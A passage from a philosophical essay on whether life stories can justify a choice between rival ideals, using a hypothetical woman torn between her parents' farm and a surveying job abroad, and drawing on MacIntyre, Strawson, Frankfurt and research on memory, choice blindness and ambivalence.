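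Lippitt replies that the judge himself finds "a certain unity, a certain coherence" in lives devoted to wealth or glory, yet considers those lives inadequate. The judge's case depends on much more than unity, including belief in God, the need to repent, and a duty to marry and to work for a living. Someone who doubts all this won't be persuaded just because the judge's life makes a good story.

MacIntyre would concede part of this. In a passage that Corfield quotes from the 1977 essay, MacIntyre says that narrative "requires an evaluative framework" in which good or bad character helps to bring about happy or unhappy outcomes. The test in Ana's case relied on two values, honesty with herself about her motives and care for what her father needs.

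But these were already her values, and she could hold them whichever ideal she chose. The story helped her see that she was falling short of them. She could have valued honesty about her motives all her life without noticing that she had mistaken worry for a wish to farm. To notice it, she had to compare the phone calls, the diary and the six weeks and see what changed together.

Some of the people MacIntyre wrote about late in his career changed in a similar way. Lutz describes MacIntyre's account of Vasily Grossman, who went from a compliant Soviet novelist to a courageous witness against Soviet tyranny. According to Lutz, Grossman's commitment to truthfulness and justice transformed him, though others with apparently the same education and moral formation did not change in this way. MacIntyre chose such cases to illustrate his theory, so they are evidence that people can learn like this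 but not that they often do.

The test also fails when a person's two ideals share no relevant value. Suppose Ana, when she thinks as a loyal daughter, considers it self-indulgent to examine her motives. Then she would not accept the discovery about her worry as a reason, and the argument could not get past its third step.

In *Against Narrativity*, Strawson, like Vice, rejects Taylor's argument that people must understand their lives as stories. Reasoning in transitions does not depend on that argument. An Episodic Ana could accept, as a separate insight, that she had confused worry with a wish to farm, without caring whether it fitted into a story of her life. Because the test depends less on narrative, it suits more people than comparing life stories does.

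### Whether a good storyteller can win either way

A gifted storyteller could perhaps make any change sound like a gain. Lippitt imagines a man who explains his affairs by saying that he is a creative artist whose work would suffer under conventional rules, and that coping with his infidelity has strengthened his wife's character. Someone else might call him an immature old rake who can't resist an attractive younger woman. The first story is more interesting, but the second may well be nearer the truth. The artist could also mislead without saying anything false. Lippitt borrows the philosopher R. G. Collingwood's remark that omissions may be falsifications.

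Accusing the other side of hidden motives is especially easy. Rudd says the judge may see A as a victim of false consciousness, who won't acknowledge his own nature because he fears what it would demand of him. Lippitt points out that one could say the same of the judge, who may fear the demands of a genuinely religious life.

Even sincere people and experts can make this mistake. Lutz summarises MacIntyre's history of Catholic philosophy, in which the leading thinkers after Thomas Aquinas made changes that they considered improvements but that, at least from a Thomist's point of view, harmed the tradition. So if Ana experiences a change as a gain, that is only weak evidence that it is one.

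MacIntyre answers that a story has to be true as well as consistent. Like Plantikow, he thinks that facts already involve interpretation, but Ana only needs facts that she would describe the same way whichever ideal she favoured, such as whether her father came to the phone.

A difference between the two moves is evidence, then, if it rests on things Ana could find out without first believing the winning story. Her mother, for example, remembered what Ana used to ask on the phone without knowing why it mattered. The explanation should also lead Ana to expect something that might not have happened. If worry was behind her longing, the longing should have faded while she was away and knew her father was well. It did fade, but she could instead have spent the six weeks missing the hay.

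A difference in how convincing two stories seem is only style if it disappears when someone changes the wording. "I woke up" and "I ran away" can describe the same train journey. Ana has had more practice telling the homecoming story, so she could ask an articulate friend who believes the other story to tell it as well as possible. If the two stories then seem equally convincing, the difference was in the telling, but if the friend has to make up a new excuse for every awkward fact, the difference is real.

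Rudd similarly compares the judge and A to rival scientific theories. Each is consistent with its own principles, but one is simple and the other needs many special assumptions. Lippitt rejects the comparison because it ignores A's insight that the judge's case has real weaknesses. He is right about A, and his criticism suggests that, for a comparison to be fair, the winning story must also preserve whatever the losing side got right. Ana meets this condition if she explains the Sunday calls as concern for her father, which the loyal daughter was right to feel, but not if she dismisses them as weakness.

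### Whether Ana needs a whole life

Lippitt's broadest criticism is that MacIntyre never makes clear what he means by a "whole life". He cites Ricoeur, who points out that a novel has a beginning and an end, whereas nobody remembers being born and only the survivors can tell the story of a death. The philosopher Stephen Mulhall adds that any story a person tells about herself leaves out the moment of telling it, and that a new story that includes that moment leaves out its own telling. Christman observes that most people's lives consist of separate projects that don't connect in a grand scheme. Lippitt has given little thought to how his gardening fits with being a soccer fan, and he sees nothing wrong with that.

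He also finds the notion of unity empty, because any upheaval can become the next stage of the story. A loose standard of fit could not help Ana for the same reason. He shares Camp's worry about assumed stories, since someone who has decided that her life is a tragedy may overlook chances to change its course.

These are strong objections to a quest that unifies a life from birth to death, but they are much weaker against the six steps, which don't refer to a whole life. Ana needs only a view she has held, a view she might adopt, and enough of her past to show what was wrong with the first. Lippitt accepts that people can make a puzzling act intelligible by placing it in a wider context. He also notes that they ask whether to take a job, or go back to an old partner, far more often than whether their lives as a whole make sense. Ana's question about a job and a farm is of the more common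 kind.

A change of view can count as a gain even when nobody tells a life story. Ratajczyk recalls Martha Nussbaum's discussion of Henry James's novel *The Golden Bowl*, in which a daughter has to choose between staying with her father and leaving him for the man she is to marry. Her father had thought of her as someone who belonged beside him. Picturing her swimming freely in the sea corrects that view, and he comes to support her leaving. Ana's father might come to see her differently in the same way, and Ana might learn something by picturing someone else running the farm well.

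Giving up the whole life has a drawback, though. MacIntyre hoped that a person could find out what is good for her by asking how to complete the unity of her life. The six steps only compare views she has already thought of. Ana might do better than either of her ideals by setting up as a surveyor for the farms in her own valley, but if she has never considered it, the test would not lead her to it.

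## Testing the chosen story for accuracy and effects

Suppose the evidence favours leaving, and Ana now thinks she mistook worry about her father for a wish to farm. She adopts the emancipation story and begins telling it to a friend, to her old boss and, most often, to herself. Before she signs the contract, she should check whether the story is true and how it affects her and the people in it.

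Accuracy comes first, because Ana accepts the story as a reason to leave only as long as she believes that it explains her past. If she found out that one of its main claims was false, she would have to stop accepting it, however much it had cheered her up. A false story can also mislead her after she has acted on it. If she leaves believing that her parents kept her at home, and forgets how hard it was to tell her father she was going, she won't watch for the same reluctance abroad. She might then spend years in a job she dislikes because she can't face telling her boss she wants to leave.

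### Revision with and without a motive

The danger is what Strawson calls revision, the unconscious falsification of one's past in telling it. He writes in *Against Narrativity* that he has no doubt revision compromises almost all human Narrativity.

Strawson thinks people can revise their life stories without flattering themselves, contrary to a common assumption. He calls revision "charged" when a moral emotion such as pride, shame or guilt motivates it. He quotes Nietzsche's remark that when memory and pride disagree about what someone did, memory eventually yields. But charged revision can also lead people to remember themselves as worse than they were or forget the good they have done. Other revision has no such motive. A person who likes to find a pattern in her life but has a bad memory may fill the gaps simply to get a coherent story. So Ana can't rule out revision in her story by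 pointing out that she comes out of it badly, or that she has nothing to gain from it.

Strawson's example of revision without a motive is John Dean, the White House lawyer who told a Senate committee in 1973 about his conversations with President Nixon. Recordings of those conversations later showed that Dean was right about each person's basic position but wrong about exactly what was said in a given meeting. Strawson sees no reason to think that strong emotion distorted Dean's memory. But the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who compared the testimony with the recordings in "John Dean's Memory: A Case Study" (1981), found that Dean tended to put himself nearer the centre of events than the recordings show he was, and attributed this to Dean's ambition. The case is therefore good evidence that sincere testimony can contain positive mistakes, but a poor example of mistakes without a motive.

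Ana's story rests partly on a pattern over many phone calls and partly on the one conversation in which she turned down the hired man. If her memory works as Dean's did, she can trust the pattern more than the conversation. She should also be careful with her memory of the call about her father's back. Strawson mentions "flashbulb" memories, such as where someone was when she heard of Kennedy's assassination. Such memories can be surprisingly inaccurate, even though people feel certain of them.

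Memory always selects and rearranges, but Strawson thinks it can do so without inventing anything. In his view, some people are "fabulists all the way down", while others' memories stay basically faithful however much they reshape them. He also says that someone who changes her view of her past because she sees it more clearly is not revising. Because a person can tell her life as a story without falsifying it, he concedes that the ethical Narrativity thesis survives this particular objection. So Ana isn't revising merely because she now describes the same seven years differently. She would be revising if her new description depended on things that never happened.

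### Whether every retelling alters a memory

Strawson thinks that the more people recall and narrate themselves, the further they risk moving from the truth. He takes this to follow from how the brain stores memories, since "every studied conscious recall of past events brings an alteration". He cites a magazine article and a 2002 paper that reported experiments on reconsolidation in rats. According to the theory of reconsolidation, recalling a memory makes it unstable for some hours before the brain stores it again, and whatever the person takes in during that time may become part of the memory.

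Several later experiments on people fit the theory. *Controlling unwanted memories*, a review, describes one in which Hupbach and colleagues had people learn a set of 20 objects and, two days later, a second set. Some were reminded of the first set just before learning the second. When they tried to recall the first set two days later, they mixed in objects from the second. St Jacques and Schacter found something similar with real museum visits. They used people's own photographs to remind them of a visit, then showed them pictures from a different tour. The reminder made people more likely to think later that they had seen things from the other tour.

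Speer, Ibrahim and colleagues (2021), in *Finding positive meaning in memories of negative events adaptively updates memory*, studied something closer to what Ana is doing. In one of their experiments, 91 people each wrote about ten bad memories. About half of them then wrote about the positive side of each memory, while the others just recalled it again. Everyone wrote the memories down again a week later and two months later. Those who had looked for the positive side felt better about the events and described them more positively, and about a tenth of what they had written while looking for it now appeared in their accounts of the events themselves. But after two months their accounts still contained about 73 per cent of the original details, compared with about 80 per cent in the other group.

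If Ana has asked herself what good came of her father's injury, she may remember that year as better than it was, though her memory of it is probably still recognisable.

Psychologists disagree about whether reconsolidation explains such changes. In a further experiment with 72 people, Speer and colleagues found that feelings improved only in those who looked for the positive side ten minutes after recalling a memory and took the test a day later. The theory predicts this timing, but each group had only about 24 people. Kiley and Parks (2022), in *Mechanisms of Memory Updating*, found that new material changed old memories only when people were in the same mood at every session, which suggests that mood matters more than any unstable period. Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, tried to repeat their laboratory's earlier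 finding that a particular kind of reminder followed by a drug weakened learned fear, but found no such effect. That experiment concerned fear, not life stories, but it is a reason not to assume that memories change automatically.

Recalling an event without then receiving new material may even protect the memory. *Post-retrieval Distortions of Self-Referential Negative Memory* reports an experiment in which people learned about unpleasant events by imagining themselves in them. People who were reminded of the events and then given new material later recalled more false details, while those who were only reminded remembered the events better than the other two groups.

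So Strawson overstates the case when he calls the drift inevitable. His warning still fits storytelling better than memory in general, because a storyteller rarely just recalls. Each time Ana tells her friend about the Sunday calls, she also explains them, and she does so when, if the theory is right, the memory is easiest to change. She should write down what she remembers of the calls, without saying what they meant, before she tells the story many more times. She should also ask her mother "What did I usually ask about?" rather than "Didn't I only ask about the animals when Dad wouldn't come to the phone?", which suggests the answer. The diary is better evidence than either woman's memory, since Ana wrote it before she had a story to protect.

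### Reasons for choices that people did not make

Ana might recount every event correctly and still be wrong about what she wants. The best-known evidence that people can misreport their own preferences comes from experiments on choice blindness.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People immediately noticed 46 of 354 swaps, or 13 per cent. They did somewhat better with unlimited time to choose, but no group caught more than 27 per cent.

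Almost everyone gave reasons. Independent raters who did not know which choices were real found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between the reasons people gave for their own choices and for the swapped ones. Some people praised a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair after they had picked a blonde. Others praised a feature of the face they had actually chosen, such as a smile, while looking at a solemn woman.

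Newer work casts doubt on choice blindness. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose the more beautiful of two colour photographs, and swapped eight of the 30 choices. Participants objected to 56 per cent of the swaps. After the researchers explained the trick, participants could identify 84 per cent, including most of those they had let pass. This alone doesn't prove that they had noticed at the time, because they could have worked it out later by remembering which picture they had preferred. But their pupils had also widened at the swapped pictures they said nothing about, as they did at those they objected to. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

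A second experiment used black-and-white faces, closer to those in the original experiment, and its results are less clear. The 23 participants could later identify only 29 per cent of the swaps they had let pass, though their pupils had again widened. Politeness probably also affects how many swaps people report. In three experiments, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues found that people report more swaps when the experimenter seems unreliable (*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, 2025). The 13 per cent in the original study is therefore a bad estimate of how often people know what they chose.

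The finding that matters more for Ana still holds. Eight of the ten silent people in the experiment by Grassi and colleagues said they had given reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen. Whether or not people notice the swap, they can explain a choice they never made, and they sound no less sincere than when they explain a real one. So Ana's fluent explanation of why she wants to leave meets Schechtman's articulation constraint, but it is weak evidence that she wants to.

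### When giving reasons creates the preference

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether such reasons have lasting effects. In their first experiment, 140 people in Sweden used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 political statements, such as that the state should take over schools from local councils. An experimenter then went through four of the answers with each person, two of which the software had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half of the people only read out and confirmed each answer, while the other half also explained it. Everyone could change an answer by pressing a button. Minutes later, and about a week later, they rated the same statements on paper. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 232 people.

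People corrected about half of the altered answers. They were more likely to correct one if they had felt confident about their original answer. In the second experiment, people who did well on a short test of careful reasoning were also more likely to make corrections. Self-rated political involvement made no difference. When people accepted an altered answer, they often adopted the view it expressed.

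| Ratings on the other side of the scale from the person's original answer | First experiment, minutes later | First experiment, a week later | Second experiment, minutes later | Second experiment, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered answers that people accepted | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered answers that people corrected | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Answers that nobody altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

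Explaining an accepted answer seemed to make the shift larger. Strandberg and colleagues pooled both experiments and found that, when people had only confirmed the accepted answers, those answers moved about 17 points more than corrected ones on a 100-point scale. The difference was about 10 points larger when people had explained them. Part of the shift wore off within a week, at about the same rate in both groups.

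This extra effect of explaining is less certain than the effect of the false answer itself. The software altered statements at random, so comparing altered with unaltered answers is fair. But people chose whether to accept an altered answer, and those who had to explain theirs corrected slightly more of them, so the ones who still accepted may have cared less about the issue to begin with. When the researchers counted all altered answers, accepted or not, the difference between explaining and confirming was not statistically significant in either experiment. People who talked longer about an answer they had accepted did not shift more, either.

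Unreported noticing, of the kind the pupil study revealed, does not explain the shifts well. Someone who noticed the change but kept quiet out of politeness had no obvious reason to move her own rating a week later, on paper, with no altered answer in front of her. She might have wanted to seem consistent, and *The right face at the wrong place* lists the need for consistency as one possible reason a false belief about a choice could change later preferences. It also lists better memory for things people think they chose, and discomfort at the gap between a supposed choice and a real liking, which people reduce by changing the liking.

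Nobody has tampered with Ana's answers, and a wish to leave home is more deeply held than a view about school administration. But arguing for a position may change a person's view even without deception. Strandberg and colleagues describe a classic study by Janis and King (1954) in which people who argued aloud for an estimate about the future, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years, were more likely to adopt it than those who did not. Ana's two ideals are also closely matched, so a small influence could lead her to choose one over the other.

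A person can thus come to want something by giving reasons for wanting it, then take the new wish as proof that the reasons were true all along. Velleman would not object to the first step, since he thinks people make themselves who they are by acting on stories about themselves. But the second step is a mistake. If telling the emancipation story strengthened Ana's wish to go, she can't count the stronger wish as evidence for the story.

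She can test for this easily. Each Sunday for two months, she could mark on a line from 0 to 100 how much she wants to go, without looking at her earlier marks. In the first month, she would tell nobody her story. In the second, she would argue for staying, as well as she can, to a friend who hasn't heard either side. If her wish to go sinks as soon as she stops telling the story, the telling was sustaining it. In the Swedish experiments, answers that nobody had altered hardly moved over a week, so it is reasonable to expect a settled preference to stay roughly where it was. If her marks follow whatever she argued for last, she doesn't yet have a preference for the story to explain.

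### When an ending passes for an explanation

A story can also satisfy its teller without explaining anything. In "Narrative Explanation" (2003), Velleman asks what a story lets people understand that a list of causes does not. He discusses Aristotle's example of Mitys, whose statue fell on his murderer and killed him. The murder did not make the statue fall, so the story does not explain why it fell, but most people still find the death a fitting end.

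Velleman answers that emotions have a natural course. Anger at a murder builds and then subsides when the murderer gets what he deserves, much as fear ends in relief. A story takes its audience through such a sequence and leaves them with a settled feeling about the events as a whole. Because they know from experience how that kind of feeling develops, the events seem familiar. Velleman warns that people who have settled how they feel about events may think they understand how the events came about.

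The emancipation story has an ending of this kind. Ana feels confined and guilty for seven years, then the letter from her old firm comes and she feels relieved. If she then thinks "so that's what it was all about", she may only be noticing her relief. The homecoming story, which moves from estrangement to reconciliation, would give her the same satisfaction, so she can't tell from the satisfaction which story is right.

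She could separate what the story explains from the relief it gives her by rewriting it as a surveyor's site log, with dates and measurements and no ending. "On Sundays when he came to the phone, I didn't ask about the animals" would still be odd in the log, and worry about her father would still explain it. "The farm taught me what I could not live without" wouldn't belong in the log, because it only makes sense to someone who knows that she leaves.

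Velleman sees some value in the settled feeling, and Ana may well need it, since someone who has disappointed her parents has to find a way to feel about it that she can live with. But she can look for that after she has decided.

### Whether coherent stories make people better off

Ana might defend her story by its effects. She has slept better since she began to tell it, and she has read that people with coherent life stories are happier. Baerger and McAdams found evidence for the second claim in "Life Story Coherence and Its Relation to Psychological Well-Being" (1999). They scored life stories from 50 adults on how well each one introduced its people and setting, how clearly it structured its episodes, and how well it conveyed feeling and tied its parts together. People with more coherent stories tended to have better psychological well-being.

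A single round of interviews can't show whether telling a coherent story helps people feel well, because other explanations would fit the same results. Depression makes it harder to organise one's thoughts, and a supportive family might give someone both a good life and plenty of practice in talking about it. "Narrative Coherence Predicts Emotional Well-Being during the COVID-19 Pandemic", a two-year study by Vanaken and colleagues, gives somewhat stronger evidence. People who had told more coherent stories before the pandemic tended to fare better emotionally during it. Since the stories came first, the distress of the pandemic cannot have made them incoherent. Some other difference between the people, present from the beginning, could still explain both the coherence and the well-being.

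Adler's "Living into the Story" (2012) compared the coherence of people's stories with agency, meaning how far the narrator appears able to affect her own life. Adler had 47 adults write about themselves 12 times, starting before psychotherapy and continuing during it, and complete a measure of mental health each time. Raters scored the stories for both qualities. Agency rose during treatment, and the rises came before the improvements in mental health, as one would expect if greater agency helped cause them. Coherence showed no such link. Adler did not assign anyone to tell stories with more agency, so something else in the therapy might have raised agency first and well-being afterwards.

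McLean and colleagues reached a compatible result on a larger scale in "The Empirical Structure of Narrative Identity" (2020). They analysed 2,565 stories by 855 people and found that the many qualities researchers score fall into three groups. The first is themes of motivation and emotion, such as agency or whether bad things turn into good ones. The second is how much the narrator reasons about what events mean for who she is. The third is structure, which covers how coherent the context and chronology are. The themes of motivation and emotion were the most reliably related to well-being.

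If Ana cares about her well-being, she has more reason to look for agency in her story than for tidiness. This won't help her choose between her ideals, because she can tell either story as someone who decides. She may even be tempted to replace the true "I was afraid to tell my father I was going" with "Every year I looked at my life and chose to stay," which is false but shows far more agency and would probably feel better to say.

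### Feeling better and choosing rightly

An experiment can show that a story causes an effect, because the researchers decide who tells it. Rogers and colleagues ran several for "Seeing Your Life Story as a Hero's Journey Increases Meaning in Life" (2023). They reduced the hero's journey, the pattern behind *Beowulf* and the Harry Potter books, to seven elements: a protagonist, a shift in circumstances, a quest, allies, a challenge, a transformation and a legacy. In their first studies, people who saw more of these elements in their lives also found their lives more meaningful. The researchers then developed an exercise that leads people to retell their lives in this form. It increased people's sense of meaning and made them more resilient.

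These are real benefits, but they don't show whether the life itself has gone well, because the exercise changed only how people told their pasts. In another of the studies, people who had done the exercise also saw more meaning in an ambiguous grammar task unrelated to their lives. A sense of meaning that spreads to a grammar task is a poor guide to which of two jobs to take. Ana could also easily fit both of her stories to the pattern. In the emancipation story, the quest is the life abroad and her old boss is an ally. In the homecoming story, the quest is to find out where she belongs, and the legacy is the farm. The exercise would probably make whichever story she told feel more meaningful.

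Satisfaction after the decision is no more reliable as a test. Strandberg and colleagues mention experiments in which people who were given false reports of their own choices became more likely to choose the reported option later. If people can come to prefer something merely because they believe they chose it, Ana may come to like whatever she signs. That complicates Bransen's proposal that she pick the imagined life that would satisfy her most, since some of the satisfaction would come from having picked it.

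Feeling worse also doesn't show that Ana chose wrongly. Even if leaving is right, it may hurt to see her father hand the keys to a cousin, and a daughter who felt nothing then would have understood her situation less well. If staying is right, she would probably still grieve over the surveyor she might have been.

Some effects still help test whether the story is accurate. Ana's story implies that she will not miss the farm as long as she knows her father is well. If he is healthy and cheerful next September and she lies awake abroad thinking about the hay, the story was wrong about her, even if she likes her new colleagues. She could find this out before anyone signs a deed by asking the firm for a three-month contract while her cousin runs the farm. Her six weeks away last summer were a short trial, but three months over the harvest would be a harder one.

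The effects on other people matter too, since her parents are characters in the story. If telling it makes Ana colder to her mother, she should ask whether its account of what her mother did is true. A good way to check is to tell the story to her father. He may not like it, and she doesn't need his approval, but he was there. He might tell her that he never wanted the hired man either, or that he had guessed why she turned the man away.

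### Signs that a story has gone wrong

Each of the following signs is a reason to go back to the diary, the notebooks and the people who were there, but not a reason to switch to the rival story, which may have the same fault.

- Ana grows surer of the story each time she tells it, although she has learned nothing new.
- The diary contains doubts or people that no longer appear when she tells the story aloud.
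- Her main evidence is something she or her mother remembered only after hearing the explanation.
- The explanation collapses when she writes the events down without the ending.
- Other people in the story have a single motive, while hers are complicated.
- She can't name anything that, if it happened next year, would make her give the story up.
- When someone asks her how she knows it is true, she talks about how much better she feels.
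- She has told it to everyone except the people who could correct it.

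## When to leave the conflict unresolved

The checks on Ana's story assumed that worry about her father explained her wish to farm. In the other version of her case, where both pulls persist, the most accurate story about her is of a divided life, and it doesn't settle which document she should sign. Her friends say she must finally make up her mind who she is, but she should first ask whether an undivided self is worth having.

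Ana can't avoid acting, because if she signs nothing, the firm will fill the post and her parents will have to find someone else for the farm. But choosing an action doesn't require her to decide which person she wants to be, so she might act this year and leave that question open.

### Frankfurt's case for an undivided will

Harry Frankfurt, the best-known defender of unity, starts from people's ability to step back from their own desires. Someone may want to go to a party but also want not to act on that desire, because she cares about her work. Frankfurt thinks people cannot help caring about some things, which he calls volitional necessities. His main example is a parent's love for a child. In his view, how a person should live depends on what she cares about and how much. Frankfurt (2005) also thinks that the ability to step back disturbs people's spontaneity and can leave them ambivalent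 and dissatisfied with themselves.

Ventham and Coninx quote Frankfurt's definition of ambivalence in *The Benefits of Ambivalence and the Context of Suicide Intervention*. On this definition, a person's conflicting tendencies must be opposed by nature, not just by circumstance, and the person must stand behind both. Someone who wants pistachio ice cream and lemon sorbet but can afford only one scoop isn't ambivalent, because more money would solve her problem. Frankfurt's main example is Agamemnon, who has to sacrifice his daughter to the goddess Artemis so that his army can sail. He is unwilling to do it as a father but feels he must as a commander.

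Ana's ideals meet this definition as she first described them, because nobody can take over a farm and also leave it for good. But her ideals may be less opposed than that. Looking after animals and surveying land clash mainly because the farm is in her valley and the post is abroad. If that work is all she cares about, her problem is one of circumstance, and setting up as a surveyor in the valley might solve it. If she also wants to be the one who took over, or the one who left, her conflict is ambivalence in Frankfurt's sense.

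Frankfurt calls ambivalence a disease of the will. A healthy will is *wholehearted*, meaning that it stands undividedly behind what the person cares about. Van Gils finds two reasons for this view in Frankfurt's work. First, an ambivalent person can't act properly. She gets in her own way whichever course she starts on, and if she does act, she betrays something that makes her who she is. Second, people want to be satisfied with themselves, which for Frankfurt means having no inclination to change the condition of their will, and he thinks a divided person can't have that satisfaction. He also compares ambivalence with contradictory beliefs. Someone who both accepts and rejects a judgement is bound to go wrong, and he thinks the same is true of someone who stands behind two incompatible desires.

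Frankfurt thinks a person can overcome ambivalence without either desire getting weaker. She only has to become clear about which side she is on. Ana could therefore be wholehearted about leaving and miss the farm as much as ever. Frankfurt's advice to someone who can't overcome ambivalence is to "be sure to hang on to your sense of humor". He also admits that it is sometimes reasonable to remain ambivalent, though he thinks it is never desirable for its own sake.

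The advice is kind, but it doesn't help Ana become clear about which side she is on. Her friends' advice to make up her mind is no better by Frankfurt's own standards, because he thinks people discover what they care about and have little direct control over it. Someone whose love isn't returned can't end it by deciding to. She can avoid places where she might meet the other person and hope the love fades, but Frankfurt doubts that such indirect methods often work. If he is right, Ana may be unable to do what her friends ask.

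### A story that holds both ideals

Korsgaard also thinks people have the task of uniting their practical identities, at least where they can. Schechtman (2014), in *Making ourselves whole*, looked to narrative for a better account of wholeness than Frankfurt's or Korsgaard's. The idea is attractive because a novel about a family quarrel is still one novel, and a life with an unresolved conflict might be one life in the same way.

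Thomas Schramme developed this thought in the same year, using the example of a mother who wishes she were at home when she is at work, and at work when she is at home. He suggests that she look for clues in her life that explain why she is torn, and tell herself a story in which the feeling makes sense. She will still be torn, but the feeling will trouble her less because she understands it. She may even come to want to be ambivalent, if being wholehearted would mean simplifying a complicated story. Schramme concludes that a person can be wholeheartedly ambivalent.

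Ana already has such a story, that of the divided life. In that story, she isn't a farmer who lacks commitment or a surveyor who lost her nerve. It could also spare her some arguments, since she could tell her friends that she has made up her mind and that this is what she is like.

Frankfurt might answer that Schramme has conceded the point. If Ana wholeheartedly endorses being divided, she has reached the undivided state that Frankfurt recommends, one level up, in her attitude toward the conflict. That may be so, but this kind of unity is compatible with signing either the deed or the contract, so she can have it and still be unable to choose.

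Schramme's point is a problem for anyone who wants narrative coherence to decide between ideals. Ana has a reason to resolve her conflict for the story's sake only if something is wrong with a story that leaves it unresolved. If a coherent story can contain a lasting conflict, she has no such reason. A defender of narrative could insist that a coherent story must put one ideal above the other. But he would then have to call the story of a divided life incoherent, although anyone can follow it and it fits the evidence better than its rivals. He would also still face van Gils's objection that a coherent story can put either ideal on top.

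The story of the divided life is still worth telling because it helps Ana understand why she feels as she does. Van Gils thinks narrative is best suited to making sense of the past.

### The Rat Man's wish to be undivided

Velleman's objection, that the desires a person disowns go on affecting her, is more worrying for Frankfurt. In "Identification and Identity" (2002), Velleman discusses the Rat Man, a patient Freud treated for obsessions. The patient loved his father and a woman he hoped to marry, but he also hated them both and could not admit it. He once moved a stone out of the road because the woman's carriage might hit it, then decided that this was absurd and went back to replace it.

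Velleman thinks this man was ill because he couldn't bear having a divided will, not because his will was divided. He refused to recognise his hatred as his own, so it came back in forms he didn't understand, such as the need to put the stone back. He needed to admit that he both loved and hated the same people. On this reading, Frankfurt's remedy, which is to take one side and regard the other as no longer one's own, looks uncomfortably similar to what made the man ill.

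The case is weak evidence about what makes people ill in general, since it concerns one man and we know him through an analyst with a theory to defend, but it is good evidence that a person can seem to have settled a conflict when he has only stopped looking at half of it. Ventham and Coninx give another example, which the philosopher Jacqui Poltera developed from Velleman's work. A gay man who grows up among people who despise homosexuality is torn between accepting his sexuality and repressing it. He could end the conflict by siding with repression, and that might well seem to him the authentic choice, given what he has learned to believe.

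Lippitt (2015), in *Forgiveness and the Rat Man*, connects Velleman's argument with forgiveness, arguing that one important kind of forgiveness, whether of others or of oneself, inherently involves ambivalence, which an ideal of wholeheartedness can't easily accommodate. Suppose Ana goes abroad and her father forgives her. He still thinks she did something wrong, since otherwise he would have nothing to forgive. He may sincerely think every September that she let him down, and just as sincerely ask her to come for Christmas. He could reasonably ask why he should stop feeling one of these things in order to feel the other properly.

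Frankfurt could reply that Ana's father stands wholly behind forgiving her and still feels resentful, since Frankfurt allows opposing feelings to persist after a person has taken a side. If the father regards his resentment as a leftover that he would be glad to lose, Frankfurt is right about him. But if he thinks it is a fitting response to what happened, he stands behind both the resentment and the forgiveness, and Lippitt is right.

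In *The Virtues of Ambivalence* (2015), John Davenport replies to Lippitt. Davenport defends a narrative view of the self, inspired by Kierkegaard, that includes a version of Frankfurt's wholeheartedness. He argues that Lippitt's criticism misses the most convincing version of Frankfurt's position, which appears in Frankfurt's earlier work, but he agrees that Frankfurt doesn't clearly distinguish wholeheartedness from repression. He also treats wholeheartedness as a goal of human life and holds that nobody can complete their life's story by willing it. If that is right, Ana may reasonably hope for wholeheartedness, but it would be strange to demand it of her before the firm's deadline.

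Frankfurt left the difference between wholeheartedness and repression unclear, but Ana can tell them apart in practice. Someone who is wholehearted in his sense knows that the other desire is still there. She can say at breakfast that she will miss the cows terribly, and then go upstairs and pack. Someone who is repressing the desire has to leave the room when the conversation turns to cows. If Ana can hold to a decision only by avoiding a subject, her will is no more united than it was before she decided.

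### Whether two ideals can both be right

Justin Coates has pointed out a weakness in Frankfurt's comparison with contradictory beliefs. Someone who holds two contradictory beliefs must be wrong about something. But two lives that exclude each other can both be good, so someone who wants both need not have made a mistake.

Ventham and Coninx build on this with a case close to Ana's. Aoife is an academic who would have to move to Italy to advance her career. She is adventurous and loves her work, but she is equally attached to her partner, family and friends at home. Ventham and Coninx argue that wanting both is a sign that Aoife's desires respond to what is valuable in each life. If she felt no pull towards one of them, she would be overlooking its value. Coates similarly says that an agent should take seriously what she gives up.

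They add that a desire affects what a person notices, learns and imagines. Because Aoife wants to go, she listens when people talk about Italy, and because she wants to stay, she thinks about what she would miss. She will probably know more about both options than a colleague who wanted only one. The philosopher Patricia Marino makes a related claim about autonomy, that a person with conflicting values has to think before she acts, whereas someone with no conflict may be acting on impulse.

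These are real advantages, but a wholehearted Aoife could have some of them too. Frankfurt asks her only to stop identifying with the pull of home, not to stop feeling it, and a wish she doesn't identify with could still make her notice things. The two views differ more clearly after she has chosen, because Coates thinks that a person can act on one desire and go on identifying with the other. Suppose Aoife takes the job and a year later her mother falls ill. If she still identifies with the life at home, she can reconsider her decision without feeling that she has become somebody else, whereas if she settled the question of who she was when she left, she has to reopen it.

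Ambivalence can also be bad for her. Ventham and Coninx accept that she might take the job and spend so much time travelling home that she does badly at work and is no use to her family either. They also accept that committing herself fully could relieve her of stress, regret and endless deliberation, and that this can be a good reason to do it. But they deny that she must do it to be a well-functioning agent. Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, argue against Frankfurt using cases in which ambivalence makes a person's life go better. Frankfurt can accept that ambivalence is sometimes useful, as he accepts that it is sometimes wise. He can't accept that it may be the *right* attitude to a situation with real value on both sides, so Coates's argument matters more than a list of benefits.

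Ventham and Coninx also draw on research about suicide. Many people who feel suicidal want both to die and to live, and losing that ambivalence may be the greatest danger for them. Ventham and Coninx cite the psychologist Craig Bryan, who recommends increasing people's ambivalence when they feel driven to end their lives, because it gives them time and helps them see other ways forward. Bryan also argues that suicidal behaviour has more to do with the lack of a strong wish to live than with a strong wish to die. In a 2005 study that Ventham and Coninx cite, patients whose wish to live was at least as strong as their wish to die were less likely to die by suicide.

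This refutes the idea that a person is always better off undivided. It doesn't show that ambivalence is good to keep, since people who treat suicidal patients hope the patients will eventually choose to live. Ventham and Coninx also conclude that ambivalence gives doctors no reason to override a patient's wishes, as it might if it were a defect of agency. They think any intrusive measure needs other grounds, such as the wish to die itself.

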